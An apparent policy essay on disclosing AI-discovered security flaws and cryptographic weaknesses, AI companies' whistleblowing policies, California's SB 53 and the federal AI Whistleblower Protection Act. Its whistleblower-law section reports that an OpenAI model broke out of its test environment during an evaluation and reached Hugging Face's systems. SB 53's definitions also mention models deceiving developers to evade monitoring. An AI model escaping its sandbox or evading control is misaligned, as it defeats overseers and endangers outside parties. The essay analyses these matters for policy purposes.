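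The White House announced no deadline for vendors to repair a flaw or for the government to publish it. Trump's order, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, calls for the clearinghouse only to coordinate and prioritize repairs. Any publication date would presumably come from CISA's existing disclosure program. The lack of a deadline is consistent with the case for limited circulation, but it means outsiders could not tell whether a flaw had stayed secret for six months because it was hard to repair or because nobody was working on it.

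Companies also have reasons to hesitate before they report. The Treasury has promised banks that their scan results will stay private and away from regulators. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* notes that this promise is in tension with Gold Eagle's task of sharing findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, told the newspaper that the biggest risk was handing over details of sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them and how those people might use them.

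A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to a thief. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that intruders have entered some Treasury systems, an FBI database and a CIA analysis system since the launch. The article mentions no breach of Gold Eagle itself, but its host was among the victims.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. For example, Gongora's *Digital security* explains that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but hard to work out which primes produced the answer. Two widely used methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on such problems. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards based on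 different mathematics.

From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Their warnings stayed secret for months.

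On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and did not identify the affected systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also reports that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

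The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Only small, tightly defined teams in close contact with the agency would continue the work, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research, and that it is unclear whether every company complied.

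In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

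The case for withholding details is especially strong for a method of breaking current encryption, because replacing that encryption takes years. The US government gives its agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Devices that check signatures in firmware or hardware may need physical replacement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. New encryption cannot protect data they have already copied, but keeping the method secret might protect it for somewhat longer.

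Anthropic has been more open about weaknesses that put no working system at risk. In July it published weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the common cipher AES (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). On 30 November it published results on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. It had first shown the results to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. Panel members judged a practical attack to be very far off, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

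### Whether to slow the research as well

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that finders should be careful about what they publish but opposes slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to assess and fix the problem. But she also argues that people trust cryptographic methods because researchers have tried for decades to break them and failed. She adds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories, so a pause would deprive defenders of knowledge that adversaries may gain anyway. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument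 does not depend on it.

The officials' fear of theft is a serious reply, because a company that never does the research has no results to steal. A pause makes sense if China is more likely to steal the method than to discover it. The companies' own experience suggests that discovery is more likely, since two of them separately found weaknesses within months. But they have not said whether these were the same weaknesses, and both have far more computing power than most rivals.

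Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement and announced no pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) presented this as apparent confirmation that their tests were continuing. But the companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Depending on how the companies apply them, these safeguards may make it harder for outside cryptographers to do the open testing that Goldwasser values.

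### Outsiders cannot check the claims

When a company withholds its method, outsiders have to trust its claims that a weakness exists and that the danger is not immediate. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code to see whether it works. A result that only makes an attack faster is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts often still have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

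A company with a complete attack on the encryption could keep its method secret and still prove that the attack works by solving a challenge set by outsiders. The AI companies say they have not broken the encryption, so they probably cannot do this.

Other people with access have vouched for the finding. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called it "a big deal". Their statements make it unlikely that the companies invented the weaknesses, but Whitehouse's center belongs to Britain's signals intelligence agency and Cloudflare is one of the trusted parties. Review by independent cryptographers would be more convincing. Anthropic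 arranged such a review for its lattice results, but the joint statement names no outside reviewers of the withheld findings.

Secrecy also caused confusion. For three days, the public knew of Anthropic's lattice paper and an official warning about unnamed discoveries, and Infosecurity Magazine connected the two. A reader could have concluded that the new standards were the weak ones and put off adopting them, which is the opposite of what the NSA wanted. The companies corrected this on 5 December by saying the findings were unrelated. They could have said so on the first day without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

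### People without access stay exposed

Restricting access to a model can prevent a small hospital from using it to search its own systems for flaws. Supporters of restricted access can reply that when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, all of its customers can install the fix. US banks with access to Mythos have also passed findings to community and regional banks without it, according to Quartz. Neither practice helps an organization that depends on old or custom software no partner has examined.

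The cryptography case is unusual because the remedy was already public. An organization can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old methods, but without that knowledge it can't judge how urgent the change is. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. British guidance gives large organizations until 2035. The AI companies have more money and engineers than most, but the gap between those dates is large enough that others might reasonably ask whether they should hurry too. When someone asked what was affected, Prince told people to assume anything that used RSA or elliptic curves.

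### The recipient may want the flaw to stay open

The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and once it reports a flaw for repair, it can no longer use it. This conflict has already affected its work. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard. In 2015 the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 to stop NIST from consulting the NSA to alter standards, but the measure did not make it into the final bill. Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026) reports that the measure's sponsor, Thomas Massie, now expects AI to uncover other hidden weaknesses. If he is right, a pause in research would also protect the government's own backdoors.

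The US government handles this conflict of interest through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, defense and civilian departments. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement. It then decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for the government's use. The charter favors disclosure in most cases, but the board deliberates in secret and the NSA provides its secretariat. Agreements with private companies can also restrict what the government discloses.

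An AI company that reports a flaw still knows about it, so the government would need the company's cooperation to keep it secret. This gives some protection to Glasswing partners and others who can go directly to a vendor. The protection is weaker in the cryptography case, where the companies agreed to consult the government on what to publish and did not mention the equities process in their statement.

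The NSA's conduct in December is somewhat reassuring. VandeHei reports that it issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, and an agency that wanted everyone to keep using weak encryption would be unlikely to urge people to replace it. But its detailed guidance was mainly for American national security systems. Replacing the encryption in those systems first would protect American secrets while leaving slower countries' communications readable, so the warning is compatible with both of the agency's jobs.

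## The case for raising concerns inside the company first

When an employee reports a danger to the company that created it, the company has a conflict of interest much like the NSA's, because it may prefer to leave things as they are. AI companies still ask their staff to raise concerns internally first.

One reason to raise concerns internally first is that colleagues can check whether a technical worry is justified. Suppose a researcher sees an unreleased model give useful advice on making a pathogen during a test, but doesn't know that another team has already built a filter for such requests. A colleague could explain this in an afternoon, while a regulator might need weeks to find out. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) recommends ordinary discussion for most safety concerns because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor".

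The company can also act fastest, since it controls the model. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Whistleblowing* (2026), written for corporate clients, adds that early internal reports let a company resolve issues "while maintaining control", which appeals to management whether or not it helps the public. There is some evidence that internal reporting works. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people working in AI, cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. However, this may be because well-run companies both attract more reports and break fewer laws.

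The companies also argue that they need to protect their secrets. In a statement accompanying its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. It forbids revealing them except in legally protected disclosures, partly because its technology has implications for national security. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used the trade-secret argument to lobby against laws containing whistleblower protections, though Anthropic later supported California's law. Regulators can keep secrets too, so the argument is stronger against going to the press than to the authorities.

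Most whistleblowers already try the company first. AIWI notes that three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so, according to the agency's 2021 report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that almost all the whistleblowers its writer had worked with had tried an official internal channel before approaching the media. Companies therefore usually get the first chance to respond, but it is harder to tell whether they respond well.

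### How OpenAI handles a report

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive exit agreements. The version of 12 January 2026 is 13 pages long, up from three, and applies to employees, interns and contractors. Under this version, OpenAI treats misconduct very differently from AI safety concerns.

Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include gaps in testing before a launch and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for managing severe risks from its models.

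An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, legal, compliance, security investigators, or the Integrity Line. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns during their normal work, but they can take a concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous sender, and it can ask follow-up questions through the line without learning who is answering.

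OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, whose investigator collects documents and interviews those involved. The investigator works out whether anyone broke a law or policy and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. In some cases, such as alleged retaliation, OpenAI may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

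When an OpenAI employee raises a safety concern, Compliance and technical experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, rather than opening a formal investigation. If they are, the matter can end there. If not, Compliance can take it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and promises only to tell the employee when it is over.

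This makes sense for honest disagreements, because no investigator can establish as a fact that a risk is acceptable. But it gives little help to an employee who thinks senior leaders have heard all the objections and are launching a dangerous model anyway, because that decision may have been proper under the policy's own test.

The ban on retaliation also covers subtle punishments, such as isolating someone. It protects employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be mistaken. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The company has to be able to criticize poor work, but the exclusion leaves much room for dispute over whether a bad review that follows a report is retaliation.

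Under its policy, OpenAI asks staff to report concerns internally first but does not require it. Staff may go to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress at any time without telling the company, and the policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. However, OpenAI treats unauthorized leaks to the media as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union describes limited circumstances in which the law there may protect public disclosure.

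### Anthropic's narrower policy

According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the whistleblowing policy that Anthropic published in December 2025 covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about safety measures for increasingly capable models. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The recipient is likely to understand the technical issue, but is also a senior figure in the company accused of breaking its commitments.

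Anthropic also changes what employees can report under this policy when it rewrites its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticizes the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy for retreating from earlier promises to pause development. An employee cannot report a breach of a promise the company has withdrawn. OpenAI's category of "any good-faith concern" does not have this weakness.

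The Information's headline described OpenAI as "one-upping" Anthropic with its January revision, and the article suggested that the change could put pressure on other AI companies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) supports the comparison. It rates OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company, and finds that the revision at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. Anthropic is ahead on monitoring, however. It has committed to internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy, whereas AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about monitoring how well the system works.

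### Where the other companies stand

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features. It bases most of these features on international standards and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. The table shows its overall scores from July 2026, which use evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Quality score (out of 10) |
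|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No whistleblowing policy, but Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and bans retaliation | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A general whistleblowing policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct that refers to an unpublished whistleblower policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy, only a statement that staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | 1.0 |
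| Mistral | No policy, only a statement that it has one, with an anonymous channel | 0.5 |

The differences among the top three mean little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy promises this and AIWI counted it as a strength of the 2024 version. Google's score depends on what it told the institute in a survey. In the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, in late 2025, Google said that it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90. The 2026 index gives it 0 for seven-day acknowledgment and 2 for timely feedback. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google's earlier answers or these scores are right without seeing its internal policies.

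Low scores are partly due to missing information, for which the institute awards no points. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, xAI and Mistral did not answer the 2026 survey. The institute used xAI's answers from late 2025, in which xAI said that its policy explicitly covered violations of the law but did not select the option for safety concerns that break no rule.

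Meta's case shows how much answering the survey can affect a company's score. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), no company outside the top three scored above zero for AI-specific provisions. Meta answered the survey in 2026 and scored 8, although it was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks, under which reports would ultimately reach its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The institute warned that Meta's treatment of critics, including its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, undermined its written policy.

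### The internal channel that California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to provide an internal channel for raising concerns. A large developer is a company that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law separately protects certain reports to the authorities.

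Kodama and Chen quote the main requirement, which is that the company provide a reasonable process for anonymous reports from covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing or managing risk. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.

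According to AIWI, companies must also report whistleblowing activity to their officers and directors every quarter, tell employees about their rights every year, and have a separate process for allegations against senior leaders. The quarterly report may be the most valuable of these duties, because a manager can no longer keep a serious warning from the board by not passing it on. The directors may still do nothing, but they will find it hard to claim later that they did not know about the warning.

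When AIWI compared OpenAI's January policy with the law, it found no explicit commitment to any of these three duties or to monthly updates. The gap on updates is largest for concerns about catastrophic risk that involve no misconduct. These would go through OpenAI's informal review, and OpenAI promises no update until that review ends, whereas SB 53 requires monthly updates if the employee is covered. OpenAI may well do all this in practice, and the law applies whatever the policy omits, but an employee reading the policy would not learn what to expect. OpenAI does go further than the law in letting staff outside risk roles report anonymously.

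Illinois' SB 315 similarly requires an anonymous channel and monthly updates. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to maintaining channels for concerns and letting staff challenge decisions about risk. Signatories must also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. Kodama and Chen suggest that companies could make the policy available by publishing it on their websites, which is the example the code gives.

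### Whether the recipient is independent

In December 2025, Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a whistleblower sued. The January revision improved this by putting Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line. But Legal is still one of the teams handling reports of violations, and AIWI says it is unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, human resources and the executives.

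Company lawyers can have good reason to press for a repair, since a warning that managers ignored looks bad in court, but their duty is to the company. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group quoted by AIWI, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by legal departments. AIWI adds that OpenAI has not ruled out withholding discussions of a report in a later retaliation case by claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential.

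Reporting internally appears to carry a substantial risk for the employee. AIWI says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. A high share is expected, since most whistleblowers start internally. If the earlier figure of three-quarters held for whistleblowers in general, internal reporters would face retaliation about six times as often as others. But that figure covers only people who won awards, so the true ratio could be quite different. It is plausible that internal reporters face more retaliation, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about.

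A written promise against retaliation may also be hard to enforce. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that internal policies do not usually create enforceable rights. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, do not cover people who report only internally.

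Internal channels also lack anything like the deadline Project Zero gives software vendors, after which it makes a flaw public even if the vendor has ignored the report. OpenAI's 30-day update rule requires the company to tell the employee something, but not to fix the problem, and AIWI found no right to appeal the outcome. The employee's main leverage is the freedom to go to a regulator.

### What outsiders can check

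AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 to make these systems easier to judge. It distinguishes three levels of transparency:

- **Level 0:** The company says that it has a policy, bans retaliation in general terms and gives contact details.
- **Level 1:** The company publishes the policy itself, including who and what it covers, how investigations work and what protection it offers.
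- **Level 2:** The company publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied whistleblowers were.

AIWI's campaign page appears to be out of date. It still describes OpenAI as the only company to have published a whistleblowing policy, and its table has only OpenAI at Level 1, but AIWI announced a change in Anthropic's transparency level when Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. AIWI counted the other four companies, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, as still publishing no policy or only fragments of one. None of the six had reached Level 2. The Future of Life Institute's July index likewise gave all nine companies it assessed, including three Chinese ones, zero for measuring the effectiveness of their whistleblowing systems.

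The companies have offered few reasons for keeping policies private. In a survey that Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, xAI gave the reason "Only applies to xAI employees". Most whistleblowing policies apply only to employees, but the public also depends on whether those employees feel able to speak. Google treats its public code of conduct as its whistleblowing policy and keeps the more detailed rules internal. Anthropic said in late 2025 that it expected to share more soon, and then did. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. Another company, which AIWI has not named, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

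Trade secrets are a poor reason for withholding the policy itself. OpenAI's 13 pages describe departments, deadlines and definitions, and say nothing about how to build a model. Publishing the policy also helps employees who are afraid to ask about it. One insider told AIWI that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures, and another expected subtle consequences for using them. AIWI does not say how common these views are.

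Caution about publishing individual outcomes is easier to justify, since details of a report from a small team could identify the person who made it. Companies can avoid this by publishing totals instead. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published whistleblowing statistics. Even totals need context, because three reports a year to an Integrity Line could mean that the company has few problems or that staff don't trust the line.

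## The case for legal protection when insiders go to the authorities

An employee's freedom to go to a regulator means little if the company can lawfully dismiss them for using it. US law forbids many such dismissals, but usually only when the employee has reported a breach of the law, and a company can take serious risks with an AI model without breaking the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give a recent example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body.

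It is uncertain whether the law protects insiders who report AI dangers, because the United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. For private companies, Congress has passed separate laws on particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and a warning about an AI model often fits none of them. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception.

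Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. They can also make companies' safety commitments legally binding, so that an employee who reports a broken commitment is reporting lawbreaking. California does some of both. A pending federal bill mostly protects reports of danger, while the European Union mostly relies on binding obligations.

### What California protects

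California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Its ban on retaliation applies to every company that has begun training a model above the law's computing threshold, even one that earns too little to count as a large developer. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the strongest rights to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures somebody, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it leads to injury or loss of property. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

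Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

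- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already public in much the same form, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

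Other employees have narrower rights, but these still cover a good deal. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects any employee in any industry who reports a legal violation. SB 53 expressly preserves this right and also creates new legal duties for AI companies to violate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, considers this expansion of what employees can report the law's major success. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Any of its employees can therefore report that the company:

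- is not following its framework, or has materially changed it without publishing a justification within 30 days;
- has made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
- has not told the state about a critical safety incident within the legal time limit;
- has released a new model without the required transparency report.

The employee does not have to be right about the violation but must have reasonable cause to believe in it.

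Any employee can report a legal violation to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. If a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger that involves no legal violation, the only recipients SB 53 lists outside the company are the state Attorney General and "a federal authority". LawAI warns that this undefined phrase may not include members of Congress. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency to which companies must report their safety incidents. Employees have no explicit protection for taking either type of report to the press.

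### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. LawAI finds that the same burden of proof applies to covered employees who report a catastrophic risk and to other employees who report a violation of SB 53.

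California's rule matters because an employer can usually offer another explanation for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. If the rule covered a case like this, the employee would have to show only that her concerns probably played a part, and the company would then need strong evidence for its own explanation.

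A covered employee can also ask a court for an injunction before the trial. The court must grant it if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, although the company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

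LawAI puts the state's own penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, whereas a large developer can owe up to $1 million for breaking its safety framework. A $10,000 penalty will do little to deter a large developer. A lawsuit for damages is more likely to deter it, but that depends on the employee being willing to sue.

### Whom California leaves out

Critics object most to the exclusion of contractors. AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses or to evaluate dangerous capabilities, so a contractor may be the first person to see that a model can help someone build a weapon. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects contractors. LawAI suggests that those who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument. Companies that provide outside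 evaluations have no protection from retaliation either.

It is also unclear which employees are covered. LawAI points out that anyone in information security could be said to address the risk of stolen model weights, so a broad reading would cover a substantial part of a company's staff. A narrower reading might cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the broad wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. But a court may have to settle the question, and employees have to decide whether to speak before it rules.

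The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some serious dangers. An employee who expects a model to cause 49 deaths has no right to report the danger unless the company has broken a law. The same is true if the model might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, or if a human directs the model to carry out a cyberattack, however large. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and can cover significant harm to one person.

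SB 53 would probably not have protected an employee who warned about the Hugging Face incident as a catastrophic risk. The model acted without human direction, which fits the definition, but few people could reasonably have foreseen a billion dollars in damage. To be protected, the employee would have needed to show that OpenAI was violating its framework or another legal duty.

A protected report may also achieve little. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behavior.

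### The case for California's compromise

California's legislature stated that AI law should balance the technology's benefits against its risks. Supporters can argue that the people responsible for managing catastrophic risks are best placed to recognize them. Limiting danger reports to these people should reduce the number of mistaken warnings and the amount of confidential material that leaves the company. Despite its criticisms, LawAI counts better-informed reports as an advantage of the restriction. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a more demanding AI safety bill, was also a political reason to accept a narrower law.

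The compromise in SB 53 gives ordinary employees more protection than its definition of "covered employee" suggests. Estimating whether a model could kill more than 50 people is very hard. Checking whether a company follows its published framework is much easier, and SB 53 lets any employee report what they find. For most staff, this may well be more useful than a right to report dangers they are not trained to assess.

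The argument from expertise does not justify excluding contractors, however. A specialist whom the company hires to test a model for biological risks has the expertise for which the law protects covered employees, and differs from them only in the type of contract. Protecting contractors who do the same work as covered employees would not lead to uninformed reports.

The right to report a company for breaking its framework has the same weakness as Anthropic's internal policy, because the company can weaken its promises as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Only large developers have to publish a framework. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a publicly known large developer under SB 53. More companies have probably qualified since, but an employee who doesn't know how much computing power a model required may not know whether the law applies.

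SB 53 addresses the companies' worry about trade secrets by limiting how reports can be shared. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual summary of the reports that omits names. It should give the first official indication of how often covered employees use the law.

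### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and the bill has sponsors from both parties. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu were leading the House companion bill, which became H.R. 3460.

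The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of an "AI violation". The term covers breaches of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A report of such a failure would be protected even if the danger was not catastrophic and the company had broken no law.

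The bill would also protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as a security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An unlocked server holding the weights of an advanced model would qualify. The definition excludes the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, although security researchers would call it a vulnerability. It also excludes a flaw that lets an attacker read a chatbot user's email, unless the attacker could also use it to take the technology. An employee might still be able to report the email flaw as an AI violation if the company had failed to deal with the danger.

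Sayidali and colleagues defend "substantial and specific danger" as a familiar standard that has applied to federal employees for decades, and note that courts have not required a catastrophe. In a case brought by Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. This test works well for warnings about a model that is about to be released with a known weakness. It may give less protection to a researcher who fears that the next generation of models will escape human control, because a court could consider the danger too distant or speculative.

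The bill defines an AI violation as a company's failure to respond to a danger, so it is slightly narrower than its supporters suggest when they say it protects people who disclose a danger. Someone who calls a regulator an hour after a problem appears, while colleagues are already working on it, might not be protected. This should rarely matter, since most whistleblowers go to the company first and the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that a violation has occurred.

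The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any employer that develops or uses AI, so a hospital technician could report a dangerous diagnostic system. The bill excludes common products that contain some AI, such as word processors. Protected reports could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act, but not to the press.

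### How a federal complaint would work

A worker who suffered retaliation would start by filing a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill adopts the existing procedure for airline workers, which sets a 90-day limit for filing. The worker would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe the worker, the procedure allows the Labor Department to order temporary reinstatement while the case continues.

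If the Labor Department has not made a final decision after 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year period for bringing a claim. That is the outer limit for the lawsuit, which would also have to be filed within three years of when the worker knew or should have known the relevant facts. But only a worker who had already complained to the department could sue, so one who waited a year to complain after being dismissed would probably be too late.

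A worker who wins a case under the bill would be entitled to reinstatement with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Somebody who lost $300,000 in wages would receive $600,000 in back pay before interest. This is far more than California's $10,000 penalty, but some AI employees have more at stake in company shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The bill does not specify whether lost equity counts as pay, though a court could include it in the compensation. Unlike the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, the bill offers no reward for reporting.

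Companies could not use signed agreements, policies or conditions of employment to remove any of these rights. A clause requiring a worker to go through private arbitration or mediation before seeking relief would be unenforceable, which would prevent companies from forcing disputes into confidential proceedings.

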